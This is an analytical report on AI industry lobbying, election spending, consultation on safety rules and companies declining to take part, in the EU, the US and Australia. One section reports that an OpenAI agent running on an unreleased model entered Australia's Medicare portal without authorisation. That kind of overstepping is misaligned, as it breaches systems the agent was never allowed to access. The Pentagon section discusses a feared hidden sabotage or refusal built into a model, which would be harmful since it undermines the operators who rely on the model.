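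Two networks did most of the AI industry's spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among its other biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit must not pay for election campaigns (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

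Fundraising totals for Leading the Future depend on what one counts. The group announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project for tracking such money, listed $75.1 million raised by the group's committees. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that White's tracker counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

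More than a quarter of that $79 million went to a single Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, in which Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

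This is the clearest case of an industry network punishing a legislator for a safety law, and other legislators will have noticed. But the side defending Bores spent nearly twice as much, and voters replaced him with someone who held similar views. Calvin told Axios that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the result, which he took as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the outcome.

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. One exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

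Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Roughly two thirds of the money in her total came from the cryptocurrency industry, so that record is weaker evidence about AI companies than the headline implies. Republicans also did badly overall that night, and anger about data centres helped the Democrats, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Some of the losses may therefore have had nothing to do with who paid for the advertisements.

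Most of the general election money went to candidates who were almost certain to win. Such spending can't change who sits in Congress, but it may help a donor get a meeting with the winner. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

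## How much influence consultation gives companies over safety rules

A company has influenced a safety rule if the rule would have been different without the company's involvement. Nobody can observe that difference, so most researchers use indirect measures. Some count meetings between companies and officials, and others compare a company's requests with the final text.

A meeting with officials shows that a company had the chance to persuade them, not that it succeeded. A rule whose text matches the company's request is better evidence of influence, but officials may have already held the same view, another group may have asked for the same thing, or the company may have asked only for what it expected to get. If a company persuades officials never to propose a rule, there is no text to compare with its request.

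How much influence companies appear to have had also depends on which earlier text the final rules are compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that negotiators severely watered down the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in December 2023. That is a fair description relative to Parliament's position of June 2023, but the companies lost ground relative to the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no chapter on such models.

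The best evidence that a company influenced a rule is an official's own explanation of a change, as when Scott Wiener said that his amendments to SB 1047 addressed Anthropic's concerns. Very specific wording that appears in both a company's proposal and the rule is also evidence, because two people are less likely to think of it independently.

### What experts suspect and what later studies found

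Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study connected with the research organisation RAND. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

- **Agenda-setting** came up in 15 interviews. A company might persuade officials that regulation would hand the AI race to China, or that they should regulate uses of AI and not the models.
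- **Advocacy**, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13.
- **Influence over academics**, mainly through funding, came up in 10.
- **Information management**, meaning withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones, came up in 9.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy. The majority worried that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would probably disagree about whether a particular rule harmed the public.

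The study measured the opinions of a small sample of experts, chosen partly for convenience, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The findings are most useful as hypotheses for others to test.

Tran and colleagues tested the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material by examining the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments to US agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses also cited websites far more often than research. This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload.

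The result doesn't rule out company influence on the agencies, since a comment with no footnotes may still persuade an official. Companies may also leave the documentation to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues interpret this difference as a division of labour. In the earlier research they review, some studies find that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computer analyses find at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

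*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument for weaker oversight was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it includes alleged violations of privacy and labour law, which may have little to do with consultation.

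### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good case to study because researchers can compare it with the 10,068 comments the White House received and published. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that individuals sent about 93% of the comments and that around 95% of individuals' comments concerned AI and copyright. IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations.

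IAPP counted 755 such submissions and compared them with the plan. The plan included three popular requests: training people to use AI, building data centres and power supplies, and cooperation between government and the private sector. It left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. The plan's attack on "woke AI" came mostly from the administration, since few organisations had asked for it.

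Thousands of people had therefore written about copyright, but the plan didn't mention it. The omission suited developers already training models on copyrighted work, but it doesn't show that they had asked for it. The president also had his own views on copyright, which he gave in a speech announcing the plan.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, compared the US AI Action Plan with the comments of seven companies. The closest matches concerned construction. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and a faster process under the Clean Water Act, and both ideas appear in the plan. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan provides for some.

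Such detailed matches are unlikely to be coincidence, but Dinesh overstates the case by arguing that agencies are legally required to consider comments. That duty applies when an agency writes binding regulations, and the plan was only advice. Other organisations also asked for faster permits. IFP found 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, and permit reform was one of the main themes.

Dinesh also suggests that Meta was behind the plan's support for openly released models, because no other company in the sample had discussed them. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 submissions for *The People Have Spoken*, including those of many of the largest technology companies, and found that IBM and Intel had also argued for openness.

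Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser export controls on AI chips, but the plan called for tougher enforcement. Dinesh takes this as a sign that industry influence is limited. However, Carvão and colleagues report that Anthropic had asked for strict controls, so the outcome did match one developer's position.

The companies were just as divided on safety testing. Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers should be required to test for those risks. IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits. The plan supported government work on evaluations but did not require developers to test, so it was closer to IBM's position. When companies disagree this much, almost any outcome will match what one of them wanted, so a match alone does not show that the company influenced the outcome.

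In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) applied the matching method to the EU's Digital Omnibus. They compared it article by article with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and concluded that it bore the companies' "fingerprints". A fair test would also count the requests that failed. The Commission clearly adopted only one of four DIGITALEUROPE requests, for example.

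### Meetings and money

Lobbying budgets are evidence of access, but the published totals are easy to misread. The main figures for Brussels are counts by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* and Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. For Washington, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports a count by the nonprofit Issue One, and Dinesh uses data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics.

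| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 | Technology companies' lobbying of EU institutions, as declared by 2025 |
| Agence Europe | €73 million in 2026 | Large technology companies, in a study limited to budgets of €1 million or more |
| Business and Human Rights Resource Centre | $36 million | Eight large technology companies' US lobbying in 2025, up to the summer |
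| Dinesh | Meta $90.9 million, Amazon $84.5 million, OpenAI $2.6 million, Anthropic $1.4 million | Lobbying of the US federal government from 2020 to mid-2025 |

The figure in the second row leaves out smaller spenders because LobbyControl (2026) included only the 173 companies and associations from all industries that declared at least €1 million. The first two rows therefore do not show that technology lobbying in Brussels halved.

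The US and EU lobbying totals are not directly comparable. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to file regular reports. The EU's Transparency Register isn't legally mandatory and has no effective sanctions, according to Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, so its quality depends on what companies choose to declare. The US federal figures also omit lobbying in state capitals, where companies fought over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The EU figures omit lobbying of national governments, including France's, where Mistral found its most useful ally in 2023.

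None of the totals separates AI safety from other subjects. In 2024 the eight companies in Dinesh's sample reported lobbying on 401 bills and resolutions, 84 of which had titles related to AI. Both figures count a bill more than once if several companies lobbied on it.

Counts of meetings are more informative about AI. Digital Watch reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025) gives an average of about three meetings per working day and reports that AI was the most lobbied topic. US disclosure reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not its individual meetings.

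Companies evidently have far more access to policymakers than anyone else in both Brussels and Washington. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. In Washington that year, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI.

How much companies spend on lobbying seems to matter less. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the least of the companies in the table, but OpenAI's seven-page paper on the AI Act and Anthropic's letter to Wiener are two of the best-documented cases of possible influence. Lobbying totals also don't reflect the dinner conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson that reportedly led to the White House accord.

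### One requirement in four texts

The EU Code, both Californian bills and the White House accord include a requirement for outside evaluation or audit. An outside evaluator may notice problems that a developer's own testers missed, but the work costs money, can delay a release and gives people outside the company access to an unreleased model. Companies therefore care about how the requirement is worded.

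| Text | What it said about outsiders | What companies sought | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, drafts of November 2024 and March 2025 | Independent experts should test the most capable models before release; in March, they should assess systemic risks more broadly, unless the model was sufficiently safe | The trade association CCIA objected to burdensome external risk assessments | Outside testing of the model, with two exceptions |
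| SB 1047, 2024 | A yearly independent audit of compliance, starting in 2026 | Anthropic's main requests concerned penalties and a new agency; OpenAI opposed the bill | Nothing, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, version of July 2025 | A yearly independent audit, starting in 2030 | OpenAI wanted federal or EU agreements to count as compliance | A duty to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
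| White House accord, 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether a company's controls work | Zuckerberg wrote the first draft | The clause itself, and a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December |

The EU Code's final requirement for outside evaluation is narrower than the March one, but the companies did not get it removed. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been evaluated this way, or if an early search for a qualified evaluator, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds none. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find.

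The second exception could become a loophole if developers offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. But it may exist because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

The audit clause in California's SB 1047 survived the August 2024 amendments, so Anthropic's letter did not remove it. In SB 53, legislators first postponed the audit requirement to 2030 and then removed it. Under the final law, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating that it used none.

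The expert group Newsom appointed supported outside assessment in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so it is hard to argue that lawmakers dropped the audits on expert advice. Company pressure is one plausible reason. Another is that Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener needed him to sign this one. Illinois then required yearly audits in a 2026 law, so even if companies got the audits dropped in California, they did not prevent them in every state.

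Companies that had resisted compulsory audits agreed within days to an accord at the White House under which each accepted an outside auditor. The summer's incidents had made refusal awkward, and the terms were mild. Each auditor reports to the company's own board, whereas the EU Code requires developers to report the results of outside evaluations to the AI Office.

Companies had made a similar promise to the Biden administration in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identifies a basic flaw in those commitments: nobody created a way to monitor whether companies kept them or to tell the public. The accord's deadlines only partly correct this flaw.

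Across the four texts, companies have been less successful at opposing outside evaluation in principle than at shaping its terms. They have largely kept control over who evaluates their models, and in the United States they have also kept control over who reads the results.

### Mistral's charge against its American rivals

In September 2026, as calls to slow down and regulate AI multiplied in the United States, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC two weeks later that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down.

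These accusations have different consequences. If rivals are exaggerating the danger to burden competitors with rules, governments should be wary of the rules, but negligence by those rivals would be a reason to check on developers more closely, perhaps including Mistral.

The American companies' best reply to the first accusation was given before that accusation was made. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported limiting SB 53 to the largest developers, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. This is a good answer for small companies, but it is less reassuring to Mistral, which hopes to compete with the largest developers and would then have to follow the same rules.

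Other evidence counts against the idea that large developers want rules in order to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought such barriers unnecessary because the cost of training a model, which can reach a billion dollars, already keeps most competitors out. Many large developers have also asked for lighter rules.

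A milder version of Mistral's charge is more convincing. Another expert in the same study, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 had this effect for Anthropic. Anthropic may have supported it out of self-interest, sincere belief or both, and the public benefits from the rule either way.

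Mistral also has an interest here, having repeatedly asked the EU for lighter rules. Officials still benefit from hearing both sides, because each company has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

### Open and closed channels

The EU and the US both use open and closed channels, but in different places. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each system.

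| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted? | Anyone can answer public consultations; registered organisations could apply to join the Code's plenary; only developers were invited to the provider workshops | Anyone can answer an agency's call for comments; the White House chooses whom to invite; CAISI deals with five developers |
| Is the exchange public? | The Code's drafts were public, but participants said they never received the workshop minutes | Agencies usually post comments; the August testing framework was still unpublished in September |
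| Is participation compulsory? | Joining the drafting and signing the Code were voluntary; answering a formal information request is not | Federal testing and the accord are voluntary; California, New York and Illinois require reports |
| Must officials respond? | The Code's chairs explained their main changes, usually without naming who had asked for them | Agencies must consider comments on binding rules; the White House had no such duty for the plan or the accord |

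A company that wants to change federal policy on frontier models can speak directly to the people who decide it, and outsiders may never learn what it said. In Brussels, the company could argue privately with the Code's chairs, but until the last three months of the process, the chairs then had to publish a draft that others could criticise.

Companies seem to be more open in private about what they want. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One of their sources is Perrigo's report that OpenAI was asking EU officials to lighten the AI Act while its chief executive called publicly for regulation. But this candour helps the company more than the public, which hears only what the company says publicly.

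Officials need companies to be candid about risks, and the evidence that privacy encourages this is mixed. Anthropic told CAISI's testers about weaknesses it was unlikely to publish, but the documents that it and OpenAI volunteered to the AI Office fell short. The testers had access to the model and could check what the company told them, whereas the AI Office had only documents. Privacy probably helps most when officials can detect omissions.

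Open procedures reduce industry's share of the comments but may not reduce its influence. In February 2024, a US agency asked for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, found that individuals sent 74% of the 326 comments and companies only 9%, but concluded that officials had not been responsive to the comments. Individuals also sent most of the comments on the AI Action Plan, and nearly all of them wrote about a subject the plan left out. Tran and colleagues excluded mass-comment campaigns from their study partly because earlier research had found that these have little measurable effect on final rules.

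A smaller consultation can be more balanced. California's expert group received just over 60 responses to its draft report, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The group explained how it dealt with the comments but did not identify who made them.

Outsiders have done best when they could read a specific text before it was final, as with the Code's March draft and Anthropic's leaked federal bill. But neither case proves that the critics caused the later changes, judged by the same standard applied to companies.

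## What happens when companies decline to take part

A company that stays away from consultation gives up the chance to influence the result, so developers rarely stay away altogether. More often they turn down one document or one meeting and carry on with the rest. Officials and the public may still come to believe that the company has stopped taking part in good faith. This perceived disengagement can be mistaken, and it can follow from four quite different acts:

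- **Refusing to sign.** The company rejects a voluntary text, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice.
- **Signing in part.** It accepts some commitments and rejects others, as xAI did with the same Code.
- **Missing a hearing.** It doesn't send the person whom legislators asked to question.
- **Supplying too little or too late.** It takes part, but officials don't get what they need in time to use it.

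### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that it created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, but outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't expressly require, may have been one.

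xAI announced its decision at the end of that month. It said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and considered the copyright rules an overreach. The company therefore accepted the chapter with the heaviest commitments and rejected the two that apply to much smaller developers as well. Its owner, Elon Musk, had also supported California's SB 1047, which suggests that xAI objected to particular rules more than to oversight in general.

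The Commission replied that companies that didn't sign might face closer scrutiny. According to its guidelines, the AI Office might send them more information requests and ask more often for access to models, because it would know less about how they met their duties. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Meta can't benefit from that provision, and xAI can benefit only for its safety commitments.

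Companies that declined to take part faced few consequences in the first year, when the AI Office couldn't fine anyone. Meta's clearest loss is a place on the Signatory Taskforce. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its first requests, so it is hard to tell whether Meta and xAI have faced more questions since August 2026. The two developers known to be at risk of formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code.

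Neither Meta nor xAI withdrew from European regulation. Meta had attended the provider workshops and told officials what it disliked about the drafts, and the Act binds it whether or not it signs. Fourteen months after Meta refused to sign, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the White House accord. Meta was evidently willing to make safety commitments on terms it preferred, and the accord included no penalties.

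### The missed hearing in Canberra

In late September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens then asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to testify in Canberra on 1 October (Stan 2026, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*), but neither went.

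Anthropic and OpenAI both said their invitation to the Australian Senate's AI hearing had come too late. It reached them late in the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). An unnamed source said Anthropic had asked for another date, while OpenAI offered to stay in contact about further hearings. A week is short notice for a chief executive on another continent, but it doesn't explain why neither company could send a deputy. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, told the Guardian, "This can't all be done behind closed doors".

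Five days later both companies testified in Sydney, before a different committee that Parliament had set up in August. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and its international special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, writes that Altman also declined to appear before this committee. But Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, reports that it had never asked him to appear.

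The companies had not withdrawn, but the Sydney hearing was an imperfect substitute. The Senate inquiry was studying the effects of AI and data centres on communities, industries, water and energy, while the Sydney committee's subjects included jobs, copyright and national security. Senators therefore still had no one to ask about a data centre's water supply. Altman would also have attracted more attention than Kwon, who read a statement to reporters beforehand and took no questions from them.

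The Sydney hearing also let companies argue for the policies they wanted. Anthropic's written submission called on governments to impose safety obligations on AI companies, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). It also asked for copyright exemptions so that Anthropic could train models in Australia, and for faster adoption of frontier models in defence. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI. Companies that miss one hearing have good reason to attend the next, because their competitors will be there.

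On 22 September, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on 13 October. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed likely questions, including whether testing before release should be compulsory and whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

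Companies given three weeks' notice cannot cite short notice as a reason to decline, as they could with the Australian senators. A company that knows the questions in advance can also choose a witness who can answer them, though its lawyers have more time to prepare. The committee also invited the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers could tell members of Parliament if a company's account of its safeguards was wrong.

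### Twelve weeks before the email

OpenAI's delay in reporting a breach of Australia's Medicare portal harmed its relations with the country more than Altman's absence did. An OpenAI agent running on an unreleased model entered the portal on 18 June. The company found out in August while reviewing its training incidents, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address. It said no personal health records were involved.

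Kwon apologised to the Sydney committee and explained that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first. There was some reason for this, since a mistaken alert about a national health system could cause needless alarm. But a government can't check its systems for damage it hasn't heard about. Kwon conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). When a company refuses to sign a code or attend a meeting, officials know at once and can ask why, but they can't ask about an incident they've never heard of. The AI Office had a milder version of this problem when it judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient.

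OpenAI did not withdraw either, despite its delay. It reported the breach although no one had caught it, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It promised to notify Australia immediately in future and began reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. The company said the wider review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

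The Australian government set up a task force to investigate, began reviewing its own computer systems and considered whether the breach had broken the law. It was also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. These measures responded to the breach and the late warning, and there is no sign that any responded to the missed hearing.

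Orr told the committee that Anthropic would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic said it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models and found none, so it has not had to make such a report there. A legal deadline for reporting would apply to both companies regardless of their assurances at a hearing.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

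One refusal in 2026 concerned Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

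That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the talks from emails and sworn statements. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

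Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which conflicted with the first threat because it treated the company as essential to national security.

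Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a risk on 3 March. On 4 March the official who had written the memo justifying the designation emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here".

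Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. By then, the government had retreated from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. Undisputed evidence showed that the company lacked the access to do so.

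In Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

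The judges disagreed about whether a company's open refusal is a reason to distrust its later models. The majority thought a supplier that rejects a use might secretly build the restriction into a future model. Lin saw no basis for expecting sabotage from a company that had stated its limits and offered to leave. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch a model that simply refuses orders. A subtler change would be harder to find, but that is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models.

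On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The dispute's effects so far are easier to assess when actual events are separated from expectations.

| | What happened | What people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Defence business | The department cancelled its contracts and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September | Anthropic feared losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers |
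| Other business | One partner replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration; more than 100 corporate customers asked about the risks of dealing with Anthropic | Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 |
| Other companies | Trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships | The associations feared similar treatment of their members; 38 AI workers warned that experts would speak less freely |
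| The courts | One ruling for Anthropic and one against | Morse expects the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, attributes the 90% figure to the department's chief technology officer. Anthropic's revenue forecasts are poor evidence of what the refusal cost, because they assumed that all the measures would stay in force, and Lin's injunction suspended most of them within a month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, bases the prediction about a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

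The dispute may also have changed the rules for other suppliers. In June a presidential memo barred them from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves. Constantin presents the memo as a further step by Washington after the contract dispute, but other worries about dependence on private suppliers could have led to the same rule.

### A supplier shut out, a policy partner kept in

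Anthropic kept its place in policy talks after losing its defence work. On 17 April, six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model. The court order also cites press reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. In May, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company. After the August ruling, Anthropic said it remained focused on working productively with the government (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

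Amodei signed the White House accord on 29 September, four days after the appeals court had upheld the designation. Officials met Anthropic and the other signatories again in December. The administration could treat the company as an unacceptable supplier and still want it to make safety commitments, because an accord without one of the leading developers would have been much weaker. Mythos probably also helped Anthropic get invited. A smaller company whose technology the government didn't need might not have been invited after a public quarrel with the president.

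Anthropic's experience doesn't rule out political risk from refusing. The government forced it to suspend two models in June, though nobody has shown a connection to the contract dispute. Other developers could also see that a disagreement over two clauses had led to a government-wide ban, and they may have softened their own objections in private talks without outsiders knowing.

### Has refusal damaged anyone's reputation?

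Polls offer little evidence on whether missing a hearing reduces public trust in a company. JWS Research found in August 2026 that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, and the rest were conflicted or unsure. Pearlman cites the survey in an account of the OpenAI hearing, but JWS conducted the survey before the public knew about the Medicare breach. It therefore can't show that the breach reduced trust, let alone that a missed hearing did. It also measured attitudes to AI in general, so a change in one company's reputation might not have affected the result.

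Officials' behaviour suggests that they punish companies more for causing harm or defying them than for declining to take part. Australia's government responded to an intrusion that OpenAI had reported late. The US government punished Anthropic for publicly rejecting its terms. Meta's refusal in Brussels didn't stop Zuckerberg from helping to write American policy, and may even have appealed to an administration that dislikes European technology rules.

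Some disadvantages of declining would take longer to appear and would not show up in a poll. The AI Office has only just begun to enforce the Act, and an official who remembers a refusal may consult that company after its competitors next time.

### When a company is right to refuse

An agreement is voluntary only if a company can decline it without being punished. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing by the DC Circuit. It says the court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

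A company that refuses can also give officials information they need, as Amodei did when he warned about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons. A supplier that had signed and kept quiet would have been easier to work with but might have put soldiers and civilians in danger. For the same reason, Meta's open refusal was more useful to the Commission than a signature on commitments the company didn't intend to keep. It would have been more useful still if Kaplan had named the measures he objected to.

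The opposing argument is strongest in defence. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which lawful operations their armed forces carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the department may choose another supplier. On both views, the government could have ended the contract without taking further action.

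A European developer in the same position would have to rely on its contract, because the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, it would have no regulator to appeal to.

None of these arguments justifies not telling people that their systems were breached. When a company rejects a code, officials can still question its reasons, write a binding rule or buy from someone else. Australian officials had none of those options between June and September because they didn't know about the breach.

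## Unequal access and its diplomatic consequences

American companies make the most capable AI models, so a European agency that wants to test one may need the US government's consent as well as the developer's. In 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos model while the company, the European Commission and the Trump administration negotiated over who could have access. By then the US and the EU had been arguing about AI for more than a year.

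### The disagreements of 2025

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Britain complained that the declaration didn't deal enough with national security or with how global governance would work in practice.

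The declaration was not binding, so the refusals changed little by themselves. But ten days later, President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules burdened American technology companies.

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. Developers had been objecting for months, but they could only refuse to sign, whereas their government could threaten tariffs. The letter came too late to explain the concessions in the March draft, but it may have influenced the final text.

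### What the EU got in the spring of 2026

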